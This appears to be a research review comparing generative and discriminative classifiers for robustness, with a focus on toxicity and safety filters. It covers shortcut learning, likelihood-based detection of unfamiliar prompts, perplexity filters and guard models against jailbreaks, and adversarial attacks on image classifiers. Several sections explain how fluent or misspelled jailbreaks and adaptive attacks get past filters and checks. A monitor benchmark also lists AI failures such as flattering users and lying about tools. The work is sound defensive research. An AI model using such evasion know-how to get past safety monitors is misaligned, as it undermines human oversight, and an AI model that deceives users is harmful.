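Kasa and colleagues object that the difference in this comparison might come from the fitting procedure and not from modelling the features. Discriminant analysis has an exact formula for its weights, which suits Gaussian data, while logistic regression finds its weights step by step and can end up with poor ones when it has many features and few examples. The objection is fair, especially since the logistic regression had no regularisation.

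They instead trained two small neural networks on similar data with the same optimiser. The discriminative network has 17,410 parameters and predicts the label. The generative one has 18,440 parameters and is a MADE, a network that predicts each feature from the earlier ones and the label. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every training-set size. As the number of noise features increased, up to 64, the generative network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the discriminative network's accuracy dropped little. Two small transformers gave similar results.

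This is good evidence that generative classifiers can rely on shortcuts, but the sharp drop in performance under noise suggests a more specific problem. Noise features have the same distribution in both classes, so their terms should cancel in the log-likelihood ratio. If they don't, the network has learned the two distributions inaccurately, and the errors add up across features as they do across the tokens of a long text. In the earlier study, discriminant analysis still worked with about a thousand noise features. So how well a generative classifier fits each class may matter more than the fact that it is generative.

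The paper's explanation is that minority examples get a low likelihood, which leads to errors. That isn't enough, because a likelihood that is equally low under both labels cancels out when the classifier compares them.

### Film reviews in slang and in Shakespearean English

Kasa and colleagues next used a language model to rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing their sentiment. In the training data, they varied the link between sentiment and style from 50/50 (no link) to 90/10, where most positive reviews were in slang and most negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the test data, they assigned styles at random. The four groups are the combinations of sentiment and style.

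The generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT, a discriminative encoder, at every strength of the link. At 90/10, GPT-2's was close to zero and BERT's was about 27 percent. This pattern points to a shortcut, because a model that struggled with Shakespearean English in general would have done badly on both positive and negative Shakespearean reviews.

Both models reportedly had an overall accuracy of about 90 percent. That figure can't come from the test with random styles, where each group would contain about a quarter of the reviews, so accuracy near zero on one group would limit overall accuracy to about 75 percent. It probably comes from data where style still matched sentiment 90 percent of the time. A classifier that used only style would be 90 percent accurate on that data, but with random styles it would misclassify every review whose style and sentiment conflicted.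 The generative GPT-2 seems to have done almost exactly this. BERT did better, but its accuracy on its worst group was still well below random guessing.

### GPT-2 and BERT on CivilComments

On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues tested networks of three sizes trained from scratch, as well as pretrained models. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
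|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last (pseudo-generative) | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked model (pseudo-generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The generative classifier had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. The pseudo-generative GPT-2 did better than BERT at the two middle sizes. Kasa and colleagues conclude that modelling text doesn't protect against shortcuts, and that predicting the label directly is often safer than scoring the whole text under each label.

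The researchers acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pretraining, so this part of the study can't isolate the effect of the generative approach. Each result comes from a single training run. In *WILDS*, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five runs with standard training. With that much variation, the 5.5-point difference between BERT and the generative classifier at 120 million parameters could easily be chance, but the 16-point difference at 30 million is unlikely to be.

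### A different threshold could explain much of the gap

Two of the smallest classifiers each have an average accuracy of 0.886, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.000. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would get the same scores if about 88.6 percent of comments were non-toxic. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would miss every toxic comment.

The match strongly suggests that both classifiers labelled all or nearly all comments non-toxic, which would mean that about 11.4 percent of comments are toxic. The counts in *WILDS* are compatible with this figure. About 18 percent of comments that mention an identity are toxic, counting a comment once for each identity it mentions, and the share is presumably lower among the many comments that mention none. If the inference is right, the two zeros are not evidence of a shortcut, because these classifiers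 had not learned to detect toxicity at all.

With the same share of toxic comments, a filter that flagged nothing would be almost 9 points more accurate than Li and colleagues' generative classifier, which averaged 79.8 percent. Their classifier must have wrongly flagged between 10 and 23 percent of non-toxic comments, depending on how many toxic ones it caught. The encoder with standard training, which was 90.6 percent accurate, can have wrongly flagged at most 11 percent.

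The two generative classifiers may therefore differ mainly in how readily they flag a comment. To see how much this could matter, suppose a classifier's scores for toxic and non-toxic comments follow two bell curves of equal width, with means 1.55 standard deviations apart. The table shows this classifier at two cut-offs.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | 3.6% | 20% |
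| Toxic comments caught | 40% | 76% |
| Average accuracy | 90.0% | 79.5% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 68% | 78% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Average accuracy matches that of the largest generative classifier in the 2026 study at the strict cut-off, and nearly matches that of the generative classifier in the 2025 study at the lenient one. A strict classifier is usually least accurate on a toxic group, so a more lenient cut-off can greatly raise worst-group accuracy without changing what the classifier has learned.

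The two studies also selected their models by measures that favour different cut-offs. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, which favours the lenient column. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, in which non-toxic comments make up about 89 percent of the weight. Weighted F1 favours the strict column and gives the lenient one a slightly lower score than a filter that flags nothing.

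The two studies may also use different priors. For text, Li and colleagues choose the label under which the comment is more probable, without adding the prior log-odds, which would be about −2.05 here. Kasa and colleagues say they also assume equal priors, but the sum in their formula includes the label token's log-probability, which is the log prior. If their code follows the formula, every comment's score is about 2 lower than it would be with equal priors. That shift is larger than the gap between the two cut-offs in the table, which is 1.5 in log-odds.

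Other results on CivilComments also show that class balance matters, though its effect varies. In *WILDS*, sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally raised a discriminative classifier's worst-group accuracy from 56.0 to 69.2 percent and lowered its average accuracy by only 2.4 points. Li and colleagues' encoder gained about 5 points from the same change.

A more lenient cut-off, which flags more comments, also stops helping once the group with the lowest accuracy is a non-toxic one. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a CivilComments classifier that did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, with an accuracy of 44.0 percent. Flagging more comments would lower that accuracy further.

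The generative classifier in the 2025 study may still have had a real advantage. Li and colleagues plotted many training runs and found that generative classifiers had better worst-group accuracy than discriminative ones with the same average accuracy. But the points in that plot are separate training runs, not different cut-offs for one classifier. A better test, which neither study reports, would adjust the trained classifiers' cut-offs to give the same overall false-positive rate and then compare their worst-group accuracies.

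### Groups, pretraining and the position of the label

Pretraining can't explain the disagreement. Kasa and colleagues found that generative classifiers also did worse than discriminative ones among the networks they trained from scratch, and their pretrained GPT-2 did slightly worse than the largest of those networks.

Differences in how the groups are defined may explain a little of the gap. *WILDS* merges rarer identities into "LGBTQ" and "other religions" so that every group has at least 500 test comments. Kasa and colleagues list Jewish people and gay or lesbian people as separate identities. These groups are smaller, so their accuracies are noisier, which tends to lower the minimum across groups. But with 500 comments the standard error is only about 2 points, so the groups would have to be much smaller than that to explain a 25-point gap.

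Protocol seems to matter about as much as classifier type. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also fine-tuned a pretrained BERT on CivilComments and measured a worst-group accuracy of 59.0 percent, using the 16 groups from *WILDS*. The pretrained BERT in the workshop study reached 44.8 percent, although the two models' average accuracies were within half a point of each other.

The results for classifiers with the label last are even harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 35.4 percent for this design and Kasa and colleagues measured 54.0 percent, again with nearly the same average accuracy. Different cut-offs could still contribute to this gap, because average accuracy barely changes near its peak. If the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments formed bell curves 2.1 standard deviations apart, a classifier could catch from 38 to 69 percent of toxic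 comments while its average accuracy stayed between 91.6 and 92.7 percent.

For an operator, the strongest results come from discriminative classifiers with rebalanced training data. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, then retrained only BERT's final layer on data that balanced the confirmed patterns across toxic and non-toxic comments. The method needed no labels for identity mentions, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, with an average accuracy of 91.0 percent. RoBERTa, a similar encoder with more extensive pretraining, improved from 55.7 to 72.1 percent on worst-group accuracy. Both encoders did better than the 2025 generative classifier on average and worst-group accuracy, though the comparison isn't equal because they were pretrained.

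Sending uncertain comments to human moderators may not solve the problem. *WILDS* cites research in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure worsened its results on minority groups.

### Earlier limits to the claim

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown in *Chroma-VAE* (2022) that generative image classifiers can rely on shortcuts. They added a small blue patch to 90 percent of the training photographs of people with blond hair and to none of the others. They then tested classifiers on photographs where only people without blond hair had the patch. The discriminative classifier was right 4.5 percent of the time and the class-conditional generative one 4.0 percent. Without any patches, accuracy rose to 90.9 percent for the discriminative classifier but only 61.2 percent for the generative one.

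Bayes' rule helps explain this failure. The model of photographs without blond hair was trained on no images with a patch, so it would give a patch a very low probability, which could outweigh the evidence from the hair. In the Gaussian example of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the spurious feature indicated the wrong class in a tenth of the examples of each class. A word that appears only in toxic training comments could cause the same problem for a text classifier as the patch did for the image classifier.

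Yang and colleagues found a way to use a generative model to reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. Their method learns to compress each image into two lists of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. It also trains a first classifier on only one of the lists. The shortcut ends up mostly in that list because it is the easiest way to predict the label. A second classifier, trained on the other list, was right 87.2 percent of the time on the reversed patches. This classifier is also discriminative, so the benefit comes from the features and not from comparing likelihoods.

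Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2022), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, found a different limit, this time on text. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone because, for instance, negation words are more common in hypotheses that contradict the premise.

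Their generative classifier removes this shortcut by treating the hypothesis as given:

P(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ P(premise | label, hypothesis) × P(label | hypothesis)

The last term contains all the information about the label that is in the hypothesis alone. Setting it to one third for each of the three labels makes the hypothesis alone uninformative about the label, averaged over premises according to the model's probabilities. When Asael and colleagues instead used a prior learned from the hypotheses, the model relied on the shortcut again. The protection therefore comes from setting the prior by hand for a known shortcut, not from generative modelling alone.

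Protection against the shortcut reduced accuracy. On SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the generative classifier scored 70.8 percent on the ordinary test set and 73.2 percent on a harder one where the shortcut fails. The discriminative classifier dropped from 90.8 percent on the ordinary set to 81.0 percent on the harder one, but was still more accurate on both. The generative classifier probably did worse because most words in a premise don't matter for the label. In a related dataset, annotators marked fewer than 21 percent of premise words as relevant to their decision. Training the generative classifier further on the labels raised its scores to 86.3 and 82.2 percent, but also made it rely slightly on the shortcut again.

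Asael and colleagues suggest using the same approach for attributes such as race and gender. A toxicity filter could take the identities mentioned in a comment as given, model the remaining words under each label, and use the same prior for every identity. This would protect only against bias from identity words the developers listed in advance, and the results on SNLI suggest the filter would still need some discriminative training to be accurate.

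## Using text likelihood to flag unfamiliar inputs

The defences in the previous section work only against shortcuts that developers have found or listed. A generative classifier might also help with texts that nobody anticipated, because it can measure how probable a text is overall. This is the sum of its two likelihoods, each weighted by the prior:

P(text) = P(text | harmful) × P(harmful) + P(text | harmless) × P(harmless)

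If P(text) is very low, the text resembles neither class, and the operator can send it for a closer check instead of relying on the verdict. A discriminative classifier doesn't compute P(text). Its probabilities for "harmful" and "harmless" add up to one, so they compare the two labels without measuring how well either fits.

A generative filter can therefore give a confident probability even when both of its models fit the text badly. Suppose developers train a filter on English prompts, and a 20-token prompt normally has a log-likelihood of about −60. A 20-token prompt in Swahili gets −180 from the harmful-text model and −190 from the harmless-text model, a difference that could come from something as trivial as punctuation. With a prior probability of harm of 1 in 100, the log-odds are 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 and the probability of harm is 0.996. But log P(text) is −184.6, about 125 below normal.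 Bayes' rule divides by P(text), so the final probability doesn't reflect how unusual the prompt is.

### Why raw likelihood fails

Researchers had suggested using low likelihood to flag unfamiliar inputs since at least 1994, but the method failed when Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried it on images. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher than that of the new CIFAR-10 images. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood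 to the house numbers.

A check that flags improbable text can miss very plain or repetitive inputs, even when they are unusual. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 10 tails. Yet a normal result has about 10 tails, and all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 tries. A detector that flags improbable sequences would never flag all heads, despite its rarity.

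The most obvious problem with text is length, since every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on newsgroup posts and tested whether its likelihood could pick out sentences from film reviews. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar text is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one. The likelihood got 0.008, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because the film-review sentences were much shorter than the posts.

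The usual remedy is perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity still depends on how common the words are, so a harmless question with three drug names can have a higher perplexity than a harmful one in everyday language. Repetition also lowers perplexity. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested texts padded with "and true is true" repeated five times. Perplexity got an AUROC of 0.196 at detecting them, because the padded texts usually had lower perplexity than normal ones.

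### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, met the same problem in bacterial DNA, where likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. Their solution was to train a second, "background" model on copies of the training data with some characters replaced at random, usually 10 to 20 percent. The noise destroys meaningful patterns but preserves much of the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two models:

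familiarity = log P(text | main model) − log P(text | background model)

Suppose a bank trains both models on its customers' questions. In "What is the remortgage fee", both models give "What is the" about the same probability, so those words add almost nothing to the familiarity score. The rare word "remortgage" has a log-probability of −8 in the main model and −12 in the background model, which has learned less about where the word belongs. It adds 4 to the score, even though it lowers the raw likelihood. In "What is the boiling point of acetone", "boiling" might get −12 from both models and add nothing.

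The correction raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 when the training data were clothing images and the unfamiliar data were handwritten digits. For DNA from newly discovered classes of bacteria, which are closely related to the known ones, AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues also trained a discriminative classifier to tell real inputs from ones with the same noise added. Its AUROC was 0.455 on the images and 0.635 on the DNA. They suggest that features useful for spotting artificial noise may not help with other unfamiliar inputs.

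Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the P(text) of a generative text classifier. They trained it on requests to a voice assistant, such as to set an alarm or check the weather, and had people write 4,590 requests that the assistant couldn't handle. P(text) had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.954 for a language model trained without labels. Subtracting a background model's log-likelihood from the classifier's raised the AUROC to 0.982.

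The confidence of a discriminative classifier, meaning the probability of its top label, scored only 0.708. But another measure from the same classifier, how far its label probabilities are from the label frequencies in training, scored 0.958, so comparing against confidence alone overstates the generative approach's advantage. On a second dataset, where the unfamiliar requests came from categories left out of training, confidence scored 0.935 and P(text) scored 0.852. The generative classifier outperformed confidence only with the background correction, which raised its score to 0.958.

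Zhang and colleagues found that, for a fine-tuned large language model, the original model before fine-tuning can serve as a simpler background model. On the film-review sentences, using the ratio of the two models' likelihoods raised AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000. On spam text messages, the ratio did worse than raw likelihood, 0.866 against 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, which makes the messages improbable under both models, so the ratio cancels out the improbability that would have flagged them. Disguised spelling in a jailbreak could cause the same problem.

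When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the background model on spam, AUROC on these messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. That change turns the detector into a generative classifier with one model per class. Here, training on examples of the harm improved detection far more than a better measure of unfamiliarity did.

### New wording and new topics

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2 with classifier confidence from a fine-tuned RoBERTa of similar size on 14 pairs of English datasets. They distinguish two kinds of shift. In a background shift, the style or subject of the texts changes but the evidence for the label stays much the same, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is used on restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the evidence for the label changes, usually because a new class appears. The table gives AUROC for some of the pairs and for one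 extra test.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Long film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
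| Long film reviews | Reviews minimally edited to reverse the sentiment | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. Perplexity averages over every word, so a general change of wording affects it strongly, while a change in the few words that matter for the label has little effect. Confidence depends mostly on those few words. The semantic result is less certain because it rests on only two pairs. Perplexity still gave fewer false alarms than confidence on the Wikipedia categories when the cut-off had to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar texts.

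For a safety filter, a new dialect or file format is mostly a background shift, and a new kind of harm is mostly a semantic one. Perplexity is therefore better at detecting the less dangerous change. It can also flag inputs that the classifier handles well. The classifier trained on short film reviews was 94.4 percent accurate on the business reviews, slightly better than on new film reviews, yet perplexity separated the two sets of reviews almost perfectly. The result in the last row of the table is the most worrying for a filter, because changing a few words can also turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

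### The perplexity filters of 2023

In 2023, perplexity looked like a promising defence because the automated jailbreaks of the time added strings of gibberish to a request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set a cut-off at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. No more than 1 percent of the gibberish attacks got past this filter. Because the cut-off was chosen to let all the plainly worded requests through, the filter relied on the language model's own training to handle them.

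Jain and colleagues' filter also flagged 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked each short stretch of text separately flagged 8.9 percent. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags would be false alarms. They concluded that the filter was too heavy-handed to block prompts by itself but might help decide which prompts need another check.

Perplexity filters miss attacks written in fluent language, such as a harmful request inside a story or a professional-sounding pretext. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one whose text was readable. Even some automated attacks barely affect perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one such attack raised the highest perplexity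 within the text in only 2 of 21 cases, and the average in 9. Ordinary texts also differed so much in perplexity that any cut-off would have led to many errors.

### Unfamiliar prompts and current guard models

Guard models are still less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but it scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Some of that gap may come from difficulty rather than novelty, because the new prompts used professional pretexts while the public ones were often openly harmful.

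Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, ran a more controlled test. They trained their own discriminative guards on a dataset that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested the guards on those failures. They also added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One was the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned only on safe conversations, which is a length-adjusted version of P(text | harmless), one of the two likelihoods a generative classifier compares. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard's internal activations are from their usual values on safe text, allowing for how those values normally vary together.

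The table shows the percentage of conversations that guards based on Gemma 2 9B flagged at a cut-off that flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. The averages are calculated from the separate results.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
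| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Lies about missing or failed software tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of all seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report an improvement from 38.8 to 45.7 percent, but their averages include familiar harms. On unfamiliar failures alone, even the best combination missed about 60 percent. The gain on jailbreaks was large, though, and adding a detector helped about as much as using a much bigger guard. In a second family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard used alone.

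Perplexity did badly on the lies about tools because only a few tokens in those conversations were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hid them. The Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili. If 5 percent of an operator's harmless traffic were in a language missing from the training data, this detector would raise the overall false-positive rate from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to its training data cut the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6 percent without reducing the share of failures caught. Operators could therefore correct such mistakes quickly once they found them.

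Other recent detectors also measure distances between texts instead of likelihoods. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found that distances computed from a pretrained language model without fine-tuning detected texts from another domain almost perfectly. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter on a similar idea. It learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and flags texts whose position among their neighbours is unusual. With a cut-off that caught 95 percent of the texts in an offensive-language dataset, it wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe texts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best existing filter.

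That result probably overstates how well the method detects harm. The safe test texts were instructions for a chatbot, while the harmful ones came from separate datasets, many of them collected from social media, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing instructions from social media posts. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 percent fewer false alarms than traditional methods on a set of harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, which is better evidence. But they assume that jailbreaks must differ from natural language, and a harmful request can be written in fluent, natural language.

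Since unfamiliar prompts are often harmless, some systems follow up on a flagged prompt instead of blocking it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that flags unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on new types of jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it accompanies and tests the jailbreak with known harmful requests. If the language model gives harmful answers, that is direct evidence that the jailbreak works, even if its wording is ordinary.

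*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to predict when a guard's verdict is wrong. The best group of methods put labelled examples in the model's prompt. On datasets left out of training, these methods judged whether verdicts were correct with accuracy 10 to 26 percentage points higher than trusting every verdict. The benefit generally shrank as the guards became more accurate. Unlike P(text), this approach needs labelled examples of the guard's mistakes. However, it predicts what an operator most needs to know, because whether a prompt needs a second check depends on whether the guard misclassified it, not on how familiar it looks.

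## Generative classifiers under adversarial attack

Checks for unfamiliar text are meant to detect unusual inputs, but an attacker can search for any input that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not it is unusual. Most research on such attacks uses images. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it.

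In theory, generative classifiers should be harder to fool. A discriminative classifier learns the boundary between two classes, and any change that moves an image across it changes the label. A generative classifier has a model of each class, so to be labeled a dog, an altered photograph of a cat would have to become likely as a whole under the model of dog photographs. This argument depends on the "off-manifold" conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from all natural images.

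Bayes' rule alone does not require an input to be probable under the class it is assigned. Like the Swahili prompt in the previous section, the altered photograph could be improbable under both models, and the classifier could still confidently label it "dog". Catching it would require a separate check on the likelihood.

### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma ran the first systematic test in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2019). Naive Bayes is too inaccurate on images to test the argument, so they built latent-variable models, which assume that each image has a hidden code, a list of 64 numbers for a digit or 128 for a photograph. To score a label, the classifier samples ten codes that suit the image and that label, and measures how well they account for both.

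The seven variants compared differ in whether the model generates the code or the label first. Some have a bottleneck, meaning the code is the only link between image and label. An eighth classifier, a Bayesian neural network, is a discriminative network that randomly switches off some of its units and averages the results.

The first dataset was MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The second was airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, with 1,577 test photographs that every model labelled correctly before the attack. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used only two classes because fully generative models were less than 50 percent accurate with all ten. Even with two, the generative models were 89 to 92 percent accurate without an attack, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the other models.

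The attackers knew the classifier's weights and could change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit. Both attacks, PGD and MIM, raise the classifier's error in 40 small steps, and MIM also carries part of each step over into the next. The table gives the percent accuracy under attack with a limit of 0.2 for digits and 0.05 for photographs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Digits, PGD | Digits, MIM | Photographs, PGD | Photographs, MIM |
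|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, code first (GFZ) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 58.1 |
| Generative, label first (GFY) | 27.4 | 30.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 |
| Generative, code first, bottleneck (GBZ) | 57.4 | 27.4 | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Generative, label first, bottleneck (GBY) | 35.9 | 22.9 | 67.3 | 56.5 |
| Partly generative (DFZ) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discriminative (DFX) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Discriminative, bottleneck (DBX) | 18.3 | 28.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
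| Discriminative, Bayesian network | 12.0 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 18.7 |

On photographs, every generative classifier did far better than every discriminative one. On digits, the ranking depended on the attack. GBZ had the best result under PGD, but under MIM it lost more than half its accuracy and fell slightly below the discriminative bottleneck classifier. PGD had clearly not found the worst case for GBZ, whose accuracy with a limit of 0.3 was 32.5 percent under PGD but 5.6 percent under MIM. At that limit, the discriminative bottleneck classifier kept 19.7 percent under MIM, more than any generative classifier.

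Some defences resist gradient-based attacks only because their gradients aren't useful to the attacker. Attacks that don't use gradients should work better against such defences. They worked worse against the generative classifiers, so Li, Bradshaw and Sharma concluded that the robustness was probably real.

### Catching an attack by its likelihood

They also tested whether the likelihood could be used to detect an attack after the classifier had mislabeled an image. One check rejects images with low overall probability, and another rejects images that are improbable together with the chosen label. A third flags unusual label probabilities and also works for discriminative classifiers. Each check wrongly rejected 5 percent of normal training images.

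On digits with a limit of 0.3, the check on image and label together caught 91 to 99 percent of successful PGD attacks on the generative classifiers. On photographs with a limit of 0.05, it caught 6 to 17 percent, not much more than its false-alarm rate.

Those attackers did not know about the checks. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also aimed an attack at both the classifier and the check. On digits, the better this attack passed the check, the less often it changed the label, which they took as evidence that it could not beat both. But at its most effective setting, the attack fooled GBZ on 28.8 percent of digits and the check caught 22.4 percent of those, so about 22 percent of digits got past both. On photographs with a limit of 0.1, their figures imply that more than a third of images got past both the classifier and the check for GBZ, and more than two thirds for GBY. Their conclusion is therefore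 reasonable for digits but not for photographs.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used this approach to reduce GBZ's accuracy to below 5 percent, both on digits and on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. For the ten-class version, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had trained the generative classifier on features from a pretrained discriminative network.

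The attackers then fooled the classifier and the check on label probabilities together. They succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and about 90 percent of digits, where random sampling made the classifier's outputs unstable. With the sampling fixed, they succeeded on every digit. They didn't attack the two checks based on likelihood.

GBZ's score explains the failure. It combines four terms, and Tramèr and colleagues found that only the term that predicts the label from the code differed much between labels. The term that measures how well the code reconstructs the image hardly affected the choice. Although GBZ was designed as a generative classifier, it seems to have chosen labels much as a discriminative one does.

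### Why a good model of the images is not enough

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues proved that even an almost perfect generative classifier can be open to attacks that its likelihood doesn't reveal. In their counterexample, nearly all examples of the first class lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. The model spreads the probability of this class evenly over the combined volume of the ball and the shell. If the shell's thickness is 1 percent of the ball's radius, then in 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the ball holds only about 5 parts in 100 trillion of that volume. The model therefore gives the first class almost no probability inside the ball.

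The second class has even fewer examples inside the ball, but the model represents them correctly, so it assigns the whole ball to the second class. An attacker can move almost any example of the first class into the ball with a small change, which also raises the example's likelihood. The model's overall error is tiny because so few real examples lie in the ball.

A more practical problem is that the label has little effect on an image's likelihood. Log-odds of 11.5 give 99.999 percent confidence in a label, but an image's log-likelihood runs into the thousands and varies by far more than 11.5 between images. An image's likelihood under the wrong label therefore doesn't look unusual. This weakens the original argument, because the image may already be almost as likely under the wrong class's model as under the right one.

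Fetaya and colleagues trained generative classifiers that were 99 percent accurate on digits and 84 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, then blended pairs of images from different classes. On digits, the blends usually had low likelihood. On CIFAR-10, every blend of the 1,179 pairs passed the likelihood check, even though the check rejected about 21 percent of real test photographs.

They also ran two attacks on the classifier and check together. On CIFAR-10, the first got past both on at most 6 percent of images, which alone would have made the system look robust, but the second got past both on 100 percent.

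To find the cause, they pasted the digits onto photographic backgrounds. The classifier was still at least 98 percent accurate, but blends now passed the check as they had on CIFAR-10. The model had to account for a lot of detail unrelated to the class, and this outweighed the detail that was related to it. Most words in a prompt are likewise irrelevant to whether it is harmful.

### Training on attacks

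Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked examples, has the best record of any practical defence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, rely on it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three drawbacks of adversarial training: poor scaling to large models, little protection against other kinds of attack, and lower accuracy on normal images.

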